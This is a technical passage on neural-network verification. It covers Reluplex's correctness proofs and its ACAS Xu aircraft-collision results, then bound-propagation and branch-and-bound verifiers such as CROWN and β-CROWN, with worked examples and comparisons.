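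Deriving bounds takes time, and ordinary simplex programs do it sparingly. It is worth the time in Reluplex because each settled ReLU can halve the number of cases. Katz and colleagues' program tightens the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those across the whole tableau every few thousand pivots.

Sometimes a bound almost determines that a ReLU is active, for instance when $b$ is known to be at least −0.000001. Reluplex can then raise the bound to 0 and treat the ReLU as active. This under-approximation excludes a few possible cases. Any counterexample Reluplex finds this way is still a counterexample to the original specification, but if it finds none, it has to check the excluded cases before it can return UNSAT.

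### Undoing several splits at once

Tighter bounds can also expose a contradiction. If the derived lower bound of some variable is greater than its upper bound, the current case has no solution, and Reluplex can abandon it without finishing the simplex search. If Reluplex has not made any splits, the whole problem is UNSAT. Otherwise it goes back and tries another case.

When Reluplex finds a contradiction, it can undo several splits at once, because the most recent split may have nothing to do with the contradiction. Katz and colleagues give the example of a search that is eight splits deep when it finds two conflicting bounds that already followed from the fifth split. The contradiction will remain whatever the solver assumes about the sixth, seventh and eighth ReLUs, so Reluplex undoes those three splits together and takes the other side of the fifth. A solver that undid only the most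 recent split might go through all eight combinations of those three ReLUs and find the same contradiction each time.

This technique, called conflict analysis, is standard in SAT and SMT solvers. It requires the solver to track which splits each derived bound depends on.

### Why Reluplex is sound and complete

Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, although their program uses rounded numbers for speed.

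Soundness is easy to show for SAT answers. The success rule applies only when every bound and every ReLU pair holds. Pivots rearrange the equations without changing which values satisfy them, and bounds only become tighter during the search. Any values that Reluplex accepts therefore also solve the original problem.

For UNSAT, suppose that a counterexample exists. The proof shows that Reluplex can never exclude it:

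- Updates change only the current values, and pivots change only the form of the equations.
- A derived bound follows from the equations and the earlier bounds, which the counterexample satisfies, so it satisfies the new bound too.
- After a split, the counterexample belongs to at least one of the two cases, because its value of $b$ is either at least 0 or at most 0.

This leaves the failure rule. Suppose a basic variable is currently below its lower bound. In the counterexample, it is at or above that bound. Both sets of values satisfy the same equation, so at least one non-basic variable in the equation must differ between them in the direction that raises the basic variable. The counterexample respects all the bounds, so this non-basic variable has slack, meaning room to move in that direction, and the failure rule doesn't apply.

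To prove completeness, it is enough to find one order of applying the rules that always finishes. Katz and colleagues split every ReLU at the start, then run simplex with Bland's rule on each resulting linear program. Reluplex is designed to avoid this exhaustive method in practice. The practical order also always finishes, because each round of simplex ends, each ReLU can be repaired only a limited number of times before it is split, and the number of ReLUs is finite.

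The completeness proof has a gap, however, because the split rule printed in the 2017 paper only changes the bounds on $b$. It doesn't add the equation $f = b$ in the active case or $f = 0$ in the inactive one. In the example with the output $-|x_1 + x_2|$, the values $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 4$ satisfy every linear constraint in all four combinations of cases. Simplex would therefore never report a failure, and the search would never reach UNSAT. Albarghouthi and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* both include the missing equations in the split, and with them the proof works.

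### Which networks and properties Reluplex can handle

The specification must consist of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs. This covers most of the requirements engineers have written for small networks, including rules about physical quantities and local robustness in the maximum norm. It does not directly cover local robustness in the Euclidean norm, because a Euclidean ball is not the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities.

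When the description of a counterexample contains an "or", as it does for local robustness, Reluplex can run a separate query for each alternative. An ACAS Xu network needs four queries, one for each rival piece of advice, and local robustness holds only if all four return UNSAT. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, show how to combine such queries. They add a few layers to the end of the network that compute a single number whose sign shows whether the specification holds, so the verifier only has to check whether that number can be negative.

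The network has to be piecewise linear. Fully connected and convolutional layers compute weighted sums, so they fit into the tableau as they are. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is also piecewise linear, and ReLUs can express it:

$$\max(u, v) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - u).$$

Sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents are not piecewise linear. Many classifiers also end with a softmax layer, which uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. This is usually not a problem, because softmax doesn't change which label has the highest score, so the verifier can leave it out when the specification only concerns the label. Bunel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most networks in practical use were piecewise linear. Today's language models are not piecewise linear, because they also use softmax in their inner layers, where it can't be left out.

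In principle, Reluplex applies to many image classifiers, but their size is a problem. The first hidden layer of DLV's digit network alone has about 70 times as many activations as a whole ACAS Xu network has ReLUs. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) run the convolutional and pooling layers of a digit classifier only once, on the original picture. They treat the resulting features as the input to the remaining, fully connected layers, and use Reluplex to check only those layers, for a box around the features. For one picture of a 6, there was no counterexample up to a distance of 0.2, but at 0.3 some features in the box led to the label 5.

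These distances apply to features, not to pixels, so the result for 0.2 doesn't show an engineer how much the picture may change. A counterexample may also consist of features that no picture produces. Xu and colleagues work backwards through the layers to look for a matching picture, and discard the counterexample if they find an obvious conflict. DLV had the same difficulty with its hidden layers.

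Katz and colleagues expected their treatment of ReLUs to work directly for other piecewise linear layers too, such as max-pooling. Work on the approach has since moved to Reluplex's successor, Marabou. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe Marabou's second version.

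## What Reluplex proved about aircraft collision avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues evaluated Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories to an unmanned aircraft: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

### From a table to 45 networks

The advice originally came from a large table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe encounters by seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each point on a grid over these quantities, the table holds a score for each of the five pieces of advice. Even after engineers thinned out the grid, the table had 120 million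 points and 600 million scores, which took up over 2 GB. Modern computers can store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and the scores would have to be compressed to less than about 120 MB to fit on older certified hardware.

Julian and colleagues first trained one large network to reproduce the scores. It took up only 2.4 MB but needed 50 times as long as the table to produce its advice. They then trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous pieces of advice. Only one has to run at a time, and it takes the other five quantities as inputs. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified each have 300 ReLUs, in six hidden layers of 50, and all 45 fit into less than 3 MB. The advice is the option with the lowest of the five scores, whereas most classifiers choose the option with the highest.

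In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 in 10,000 with the table and 1.451 in 10,000 with the final version of Julian and colleagues' small networks. Like any test, these simulations can't rule out a rare fault.

### Reluplex against general-purpose solvers

Before checking any safety properties, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers. They used eight simple queries on two of the networks, each to check whether a certain output could reach a certain value. Every solver had four hours per query.

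| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the poor results of the SMT solvers CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower than the rounded arithmetic in Reluplex. Gurobi, a solver for linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, finished within a second when it didn't need a case split and otherwise ran out of time.

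The comparison probably flatters Reluplex somewhat. All eight queries have a solution, so they measure how quickly a solver finds an input, and not whether it can prove that none exists. The encoding for Gurobi was also a weak one. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, it uses a switch $b$ that is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, with constraints such as

$$y \le M b, \qquad y \le x + M(1 - b),$$

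where $M$ is a very large constant. Solvers of this kind usually begin by letting $b$ take fractional values. At $b = 0.5$ and with a huge $M$, these constraints allow almost any $y$, so they tell the solver very little until it splits. A smaller $M$, calculated from the range of values that each node can really take, would have excluded more.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

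| Property | Requirement | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 109.6 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 | 23.0 |
| 3 | If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 networks | 7.8 |
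| 4 | The same if it is directly ahead and moving away more slowly | Proved on 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5 | If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved on 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6 | If it is sufficiently far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network | 50.1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timeout on 1 network | – |
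| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated on 1 network | 11.1 |
| 9 | If it is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | Proved on 1 network | 27.7 |
| 10 | If it is far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 network | 5.5 |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 394,500 seconds, or four and a half days, and about 1.5 million case splits. The number of splits is a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ activation patterns that a single network could have in principle. For each property with an answer, the search depth averaged at most 69 splits, so Reluplex usually didn't have to split most of the 300 ReLUs.

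The plain-language versions of the properties sound broader than the formal ones. Property 3 covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the other aircraft within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on. Both aircraft must also be flying fast, at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second. At that speed they cross the 300-foot band in about 0.15 seconds and are less than a second from meeting. The system gives new advice once a second, so the aircraft could pass through the band between two updates. The proofs hold for every point in the band, but they don't cover the same encounter at 2,000 feet, where a turn might still help a little.

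Property 6 covers distances from 12,000 to 62,000 feet and nearly all speeds, but only headings within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. Property 7 covers nearly every input its network can receive, and Reluplex couldn't finish checking it.

Property 1 has a different weakness. It limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, while the scores in the table that Julian and colleagues describe have a standard deviation of about 18. If the tested networks use a similar scale, the limit is extremely loose. A score below the limit also doesn't guarantee that the network advises "clear of conflict", because another option may have a lower score.

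### Two violations, two different conclusions

For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither "weak left" nor "clear of conflict", and its advice also differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not be the worst possible advice when the other aircraft is more than ten miles away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested, all of which handle encounters where the previous advice was a turn. Katz and colleagues decided that these violations were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

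This explains why the previous turn can score better than "clear of conflict", but the property fails only if all four turns do, including those in the other direction. Julian and colleagues describe a penalty that may explain why all four can. The table penalizes "clear of conflict" if the previous advice was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. The penalty keeps the system from ending an alert too early, and it applies even at long range. So property 2 may have contradicted behavior that engineers built in on purpose.

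For both properties, Reluplex found an input that breaks the rule. People blamed the network in one case and the rule in the other, using knowledge about the table and the design that neither specification contained. This is a reasonable way to use a verifier. However, engineers who have seen 35 violations may be tempted to find a reason why the rule was too strict, but a general explanation for all 35 networks may not fit every violating input.

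Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the ten properties on the tables themselves. They converted the table for each previous piece of advice into a decision diagram, a compact structure that gives exactly the same advice and makes an exhaustive check practical. Property 8 holds on its table, which supports the decision to retrain the network. Property 2 fails on three of the five tables, which fits the view that it was too strict. But the diagrams contain only the final advice, while properties 1 and 2 are about scores, so the checks of those two properties can't be quite the same as the original ones on the networks.

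Boniol and colleagues also report that several properties proved for networks fail on the tables, and they ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. Only property 1, one of the two about scores, is a real disagreement. Properties 5 and 7 each fail on two tables, but Katz and colleagues checked them only on networks for a previous "clear of conflict" advisory, and the table for that case satisfies both.

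Their direct comparison of five networks with the tables is more worrying. The networks agree with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the table's advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it is a turn. Different versions of the tables may explain part of this gap, since the tables in this comparison have about 450 million states in total, while the one that Julian and colleagues describe has 120 million. Some of the disagreements may also be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one. Still, the ten properties evidently leave the advice unspecified in most situations where it matters.

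### Rounding errors

To limit rounding errors, Reluplex measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau from the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, found that the precaution had not been enough. When they repeated the experiments, Reluplex returned false counterexamples to property 2 for two networks that satisfy it. Katz and colleagues had reported only one network as satisfying property 2, so at least one of their 35 violations was false. Running the network on the reported input should expose a false counterexample, but a mistaken UNSAT result would be much harder to notice.

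Wang and colleagues' own tool, ReluVal, calculates ranges for the outputs and rounds them outwards, so that rounding can only make a range too wide. In about four hours, it proved property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out.

### Robustness at five points

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrarily chosen inputs and for five distances $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the inputs, Reluplex proved robustness for every distance. At the other two, it proved robustness for 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05.

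Julian and colleagues scaled each input to a range of 1 before training. If $\delta$ refers to such scaled values, a $\delta$ of 0.1 allows the other aircraft to be about 6,000 feet nearer or farther and 36 degrees to either side, with similar changes to its heading and both speeds. The advice may not need to stay the same under such large changes, so the counterexamples are not necessarily faults. Katz and colleagues say engineers will have to set an acceptable distance for each input separately.

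Larger distances took much longer. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

Proving global robustness would remove the need to choose individual inputs, but Reluplex could do this only for small networks. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports a limit of a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for local robustness. Global robustness is harder to prove because the query needs two copies of the network and covers a large input region, where few ReLUs can be fixed as active or inactive in advance.

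They propose a compromise that keeps one input fixed but limits how much each score may change, instead of requiring the same label. This needs only one copy of the network and makes sense even near a border between two pieces of advice. They tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, allowing input changes of up to $\delta = 0.018$. When every score had to change by less than 0.01, three of the five passed. With a limit of 0.03, all five passed, though one proof took more than ten hours on one machine and two and a half on five machines. Someone still has to choose the inputs and both limits.

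### Reluplex and DLV compared

Reluplex and DLV appeared within a year of each other, and the authors of each criticized the other method.

| | DLV | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Selected points in a region | Constraints that cover the whole region |
| Activation functions | Not limited to ReLUs | Piecewise linear only |
| Largest network tested | 138 million parameters | 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters |
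| Meaning of "no counterexample" | None among the points it tried | None in the region, barring rounding errors |

Katz and colleagues object that DLV replaces an infinite region with a finite set of points, so its "safe" results depend on the assumption that those points represent the region correctly. They write that their own method, Reluplex, can guarantee that there are no irregularities between the points.

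Huang and colleagues reply in an updated version of their paper that Reluplex encodes the full network, and that it is unclear whether this can work for networks of practical size. They give the example of their own network for handwritten digits, which they say has 630,016 ReLUs. They add that the benefits of handling continuous spaces directly are "not yet clear", because earlier researchers had argued that networks behave linearly enough to cause adversarial examples.

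The figure of 630,016 is probably wrong. A common design for digit networks has two convolutional layers with 32 filters each and a fully connected layer of 128 nodes. This design matches the 600,810 parameters and 21,632 first-layer nodes that Huang and colleagues report, but it has only 40,192 ReLUs. That is still 134 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network, so correcting the figure wouldn't weaken their argument much.

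Katz and colleagues' objection has held up. Huang and colleagues' own two-dimensional example contains a label change that the first set of steps missed, and a faster computer would not have helped. Their doubt about continuous spaces is partly justified for digital images, whose pixel values are discrete, but much less so for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The argument about linear behaviour is about what causes adversarial examples, and gives no reason to expect a grid to find them.

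Huang and colleagues were right about Reluplex itself. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) ran it on three digit-recognition networks, the largest with two hidden layers of 512 nodes, with a limit of 20 minutes per query. The share of queries it settled fell quickly as the permitted change to the image grew.

But analysing a whole network at once proved more practical than the objection implied. The same paper introduced Neurify, which replaces ReLUs with simpler linear constraints and splits only where necessary. Wang and colleagues used it on a network that steers a car from camera images and has 10,276 ReLUs. The property required the steering direction to stay within 30 degrees of the original. Neurify proved this for 80 of 220 queries, found counterexamples for 82, and left 58 undecided after an hour each. When every input value could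 vary independently, the proofs covered only small changes. Neurify proved the property for five of ten images when each value could change by at most 1, for one image when the limit was 2, and for none when it was 5. This network also has only about a quarter as many ReLUs as the digit classifier that Huang and colleagues had in mind.

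## How later verifiers use bounds and case splits

The leading verifiers now use Neurify's approach, called branch and bound. A verifier first uses a fast method to compute bounds on the output over the whole input region. If the bounds prove the specification, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases, computes new bounds for each, and continues until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

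A very small network is enough to compare the different kinds of bounds. It has two identical hidden nodes, and its output subtracts the second from the first:

$$y = f_1 - f_2, \qquad f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The true output is always 0. Engineers face larger versions of this problem when they subtract one network's output from another's, for instance to check that a compressed copy still behaves like the original. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) covers such comparisons.

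### Interval arithmetic

The method that needs the least computation passes ranges forward through the network. Here $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The output is smallest when $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 1$, and largest when $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$, so the range for $y$ is [−1, 1]. No single $x$ produces either combination, but the method allows both because the intervals don't capture that both nodes depend on the same input.

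This loss occurs even without ReLUs. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that adds the sum and the difference of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [0, 2] and the difference by [−1, 1], so it bounds the total by [−1, 3]. If the program stores the formulas instead, $x_2$ cancels and the total is $2x_1$, which lies in [0, 2].

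A stored formula passes unchanged through a ReLU that is always active, and becomes 0 at one that is always inactive. When the bounds leave a ReLU's state undecided, Yang and colleagues introduce a new variable for the node's output. In the subtraction example both nodes are undecided, so the formula for $y$ is the difference of two unrelated variables, and its bounds are again [−1, 1]. The method works best on small input regions, where the bounds fix the states of many ReLUs in advance. Yang and colleagues also gave their bounds on the hidden nodes to Reluplex, which improved its performance.

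### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, kept more of the connection between a ReLU's input and its output. Suppose the input $b$ of an undecided ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. Its output $f$ then satisfies

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le \frac{u\,(b - l)}{u - l}.$$

On a graph of $f$ against $b$, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and the rest of the triangle consists of points that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce.

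For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the upper side of the triangle is $f \le (x + 1)/2$. A linear program can now use the same $x$ for both nodes. The difference is largest at $x = 0$, where $f_1$ can be 0.5 while $f_2$ is 0. The range for $y$ is therefore [−0.5, 0.5], half as wide as with intervals.

The triangle shrinks when $l$ and $u$ move closer together. Ehlers computes initial bounds with interval arithmetic, tightens them by solving two linear programs per node, and repeats the process with the new triangles. He also adds the conditions for a counterexample to the constraints. Suppose the specification in the example requires $y < 0.3$, so a counterexample needs $y \ge 0.3$. The triangles allow this only for $x$ between −0.4 and 0.4. The new triangles for this narrower range limit $y$ to at most 0.2, so there is no counterexample. For a limit of 0.01, the same procedure needs about 50 rounds,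 while a split on the sign of $x$ settles every limit at once.

Ehlers tested his tool, Planet, on 500 problems about predicting collisions between two vehicles. Gurobi and the SMT solver Yices were impractically slow on these, but became much faster when he added his linear constraints to their input. Gurobi was then usually a little faster than Planet itself, so much of the gain came from these constraints. Images were still difficult for Planet. It took under two minutes to prove that a small digit network never labels a certain 3 as a 4 when most pixels may change by up to 8%, but at 12% it reached the four-hour limit.

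### Mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), give each undecided ReLU a switch $s$ that is 1 when the node is active and 0 when it is inactive:

$$f \ge 0, \qquad f \ge b, \qquad f \le u\,s, \qquad f \le b - l\,(1 - s), \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}.$$

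These constraints force $f = b$ when $s = 1$ and $f = 0$ when $s = 0$. The encoding is exact, so a solver with enough time always reaches an answer.

The weaker encoding that Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi had a huge constant in place of $u$ and $-l$. With the true bounds, the constraints are useful even when the switches are fractional, because they then reduce exactly to Ehlers's triangle. Multiplying the third constraint by $-l$ and the fourth by $u$, then adding them, cancels $s$. In the example, the solver therefore starts from [−0.5, 0.5] and branches only to close the remaining gap.

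### Linear bounds passed backward

Solving two linear programs for every hidden node takes a lot of computation. CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids linear programs by bounding each undecided ReLU with only two straight lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is $\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

To find a lower bound on the output, CROWN works backwards:

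1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, here $y = f_1 - f_2$.
2. It replaces each ReLU by a line. Nodes with a positive weight get their lower line and nodes with a negative weight their upper line, so that the result can never be too high. Here $y \ge \alpha x - (x+1)/2$.
3. It substitutes the weighted sums of the previous layer and repeats the second step until only the inputs remain. The example has one hidden layer, so this gives $y \ge (\alpha - \tfrac12)\,x - \tfrac12$.
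4. It takes the minimum over the input box. A linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, so this needs only a short formula. Here the minimum is $-|\alpha - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$.

Terms that depend on the same input can cancel in the third step, which is the advantage over intervals. The same procedure computes $l$ and $u$ for each hidden node by treating that node as the output.

The lower bound depends on $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 gives −1, no better than intervals, while $\alpha = 0.5$ gives −0.5, the same as the linear program. Neurify and some other early tools always make the lower line parallel to the upper one, which happens to be the best choice here. CROWN drops that restriction and generally gets better results.

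Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, a method now called α-CROWN. They calculate how the bound changes with each $\alpha$, move each $\alpha$ slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and repeat. In the example, a search that starts at 0 moves up towards 0.5. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and still be sound.

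If the bounds on the hidden nodes stay fixed, the best slopes give the same result as the linear program with triangles. But the slopes also affect those bounds, and gradient ascent can improve both together. The result can then be tighter than that of a linear program whose triangles were fixed at the start.

Graphics processors (GPUs) made this approach much faster. Passing bounds backward is mostly matrix multiplication, much like training, and a GPU can do it for many cases at once. Linear-program solvers are hard to run in parallel this way.

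### A limit on relaxing each ReLU separately

No choice of slopes gives tighter bounds than [−0.5, 0.5] in the example. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between $l$ and $u$, so a method that relaxes each node separately, using only the range of its input, cannot use a tighter convex relaxation.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers, including some that solve a dual problem, in which multipliers take the place of constraints. Salman and colleagues showed that for ReLUs and most other common activation functions, the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the best separate relaxation.

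To see how much the limit matters in practice, they solved the relaxation as tightly as possible, with separate linear programs for every hidden node. This took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines. They measured the robust error, the share of test images that a network mislabels or for which an adversarial example exists within $\delta$. The table gives results for digit networks with two hidden layers of 100 nodes:

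| Training | $\delta$ | Robust error is at least | At most, by mixed-integer solver | At most, by tightest triangles | At most, by a fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To make relaxed bounds tight | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the first two networks, the computation removed only part of the gap. The mixed-integer solver did much better, but it often timed out after an hour and still left a wide gap. For the third network, even the fast method came close to the true value. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle for networks trained without verification in mind, but a minor one for networks trained to suit the verifier.

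### Carrying split constraints inside the bounds

Case splits are one way to overcome this limit. In the example, one split on the sign of $x$ proves that $y$ is always 0. If $x \ge 0$, both nodes are active and $y = x - x = 0$. If $x \le 0$, both are inactive and $y = 0 - 0 = 0$.

A verifier can make this split on the input, which suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For images, tools usually split a ReLU instead, because halving the range of one pixel among thousands changes very little. One common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting each undecided ReLU would improve the bound, and picks the one with the highest estimate. A later rule, filtered smart branching, computes quick bounds for the best few candidates before choosing one.

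Splitting a ReLU causes a difficulty for CROWN. Suppose the verifier assumes that the first node is active, so $f_1 = x$. The second node keeps its old upper line, and the lower bound becomes

$$y \ge x - \frac{x+1}{2} = \frac{x-1}{2}.$$

CROWN takes the minimum over the whole box from −1 to 1, including the negative values that the split ruled out. The resulting lower bound is −1, which is worse than the bound before the split.

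Splitting the second node too doesn't always help. If the first node is active and the second inactive, then $y = x$, and CROWN again returns −1. These two assumptions hold together only at $x = 0$, where the output is 0, but CROWN doesn't use them to restrict $x$. No undecided ReLUs remain to split, so the verifier never reaches an answer. Xu and colleagues therefore had to call a linear-program solver for some cases to keep their verifier complete.

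Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the assumptions into the bound. For a split that assumes $x \ge 0$, they subtract $\beta x$ from the lower bound, with $\beta \ge 0$. The subtraction can only lower the bound where the assumption holds, so the bound stays valid there:

$$y \ge \frac{x-1}{2} - \beta x.$$

The minimum over the box is now $-|\tfrac12 - \beta| - \tfrac12$, and $\beta = 0.5$ raises it from −1 to −0.5. The same method also improves the lower bound on the second node's input, which becomes the minimum of $x - \beta x$. This is 0 for $\beta = 1$, so the second node must also be active and $y = x - x = 0$. In the case with contradictory states, $y \ge x - \beta x$ gives a lower bound of 0 in the same way.

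Gradient ascent finds good values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. Wang and colleagues proved that when the bounds on the hidden nodes are fixed, the best values give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. They also proved that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete. The verifier α,β-CROWN is built on this method.

A test on 100 robustness problems for a small image classifier compared a new GPU-based verifier with an older one that solves linear programs. Each problem had a one-hour limit, and both verifiers used BaBSR to choose splits. The older verifier took 2,368 seconds on average, explored about 1,000 cases per problem and ran out of time on 36% of the problems. The new one took 226 seconds, explored about 510,000 cases and ran out of time on 6%. It could explore hundreds of times as many cases because the GPU processed each one so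 quickly. Replacing BaBSR with filtered smart branching cut the new verifier's average to 118 seconds.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes false behaviours from a relaxation without removing any true ones. In the example, $f_1 \le f_2$ and $f_2 \le f_1$ are valid cutting planes, and together they reduce the range of $y$ to 0 without a split. Useful cutting planes are harder to find in a large network. GCP-CROWN, an extension of α,β-CROWN, can take them from a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already settled.

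Another problem is that recomputing the bounds on every hidden node after each split takes a lot of computing time. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) reports that existing tools therefore kept the bounds from the start of the search and improved only those on the output. In the example, the second node would then stay undecided after a split on the first, so the verifier would have to split it too.

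Zhou and colleagues use each split to cut away part of the input region. Assuming that the first node is active shrinks the box for $x$ from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The stored linear formula for the second node's input is still valid, and its minimum over the smaller box is 0, so the second node is active and needs no split of its own. This calculation takes much less computation than passing new bounds through the whole network. In one network it took 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

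With several inputs, verifiers can use a split's constraint to tighten bounds in two ways. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, a split requires $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.5$, and a hidden node computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, which can be as large as 3 in the original box. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box so that each input is at most 0.5, which lowers the node's upper bound to 1.5. Complete clipping uses the constraint itself to find the true maximum, 1. It can solve for a single constraint exactly by sorting one number per input, and it handles several constraints by improving one multiplier at a time. On a GPU, complete clipping was over 880 times as fast as Gurobi, with similar accuracy.

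The verifier can also remove any part of the input region where the current linear bound already proves the specification. Ehlers similarly used the specification to narrow the ranges of the nodes.

On a benchmark about the stability of learned controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. But fewer cases don't always mean less time. On a benchmark of networks from computer systems, complete clipping left fewer cases than relaxed clipping (2.1 million versus 2.7 million) but took more than twice as long (2,846 seconds versus 1,194).

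### Tighter relaxations at a higher price

A verifier can use a tighter relaxation from the start instead of splitting. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes one that still handles one ReLU at a time, but relaxes it together with the separate inputs to its weighted sum rather than with the sum alone. This gets past the limit that Salman and colleagues described. It doesn't help in the subtraction example, because each node there has only one input.

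Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that several ReLUs must satisfy together. In the example, a joint constraint on the two nodes can require equal inputs to give equal outputs, which narrows the range of $y$ to exactly 0. Choosing which nodes to group is difficult, since a layer with 100 nodes already has 4,950 pairs.

Semidefinite relaxations work with products of variables. A ReLU with input $b$ and output $f$ satisfies $f \ge 0$, $f \ge b$ and $f(f - b) = 0$, since one of the two factors is always 0. The relaxation replaces each product, such as $f_1^2$ or $f_1 f_2$, with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, so the value for the square of any weighted sum of the original variables is never negative.

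This basic version still gives [−0.5, 0.5] in the example, because it allows averages over several inputs. Take an equal mixture of $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. Let $f_1$ be the correct ReLU, with values 0 and 1, and let $f_2$ equal $x$. Then $f_2(f_2 - x)$ is 0 in both cases. The value $f_2 = -1$ is impossible for a ReLU, but the constraint $f_2 \ge 0$ applies only to the average of $f_2$, which is 0. The average of $f_1 - f_2$ is 0.5, the upper end of the interval.

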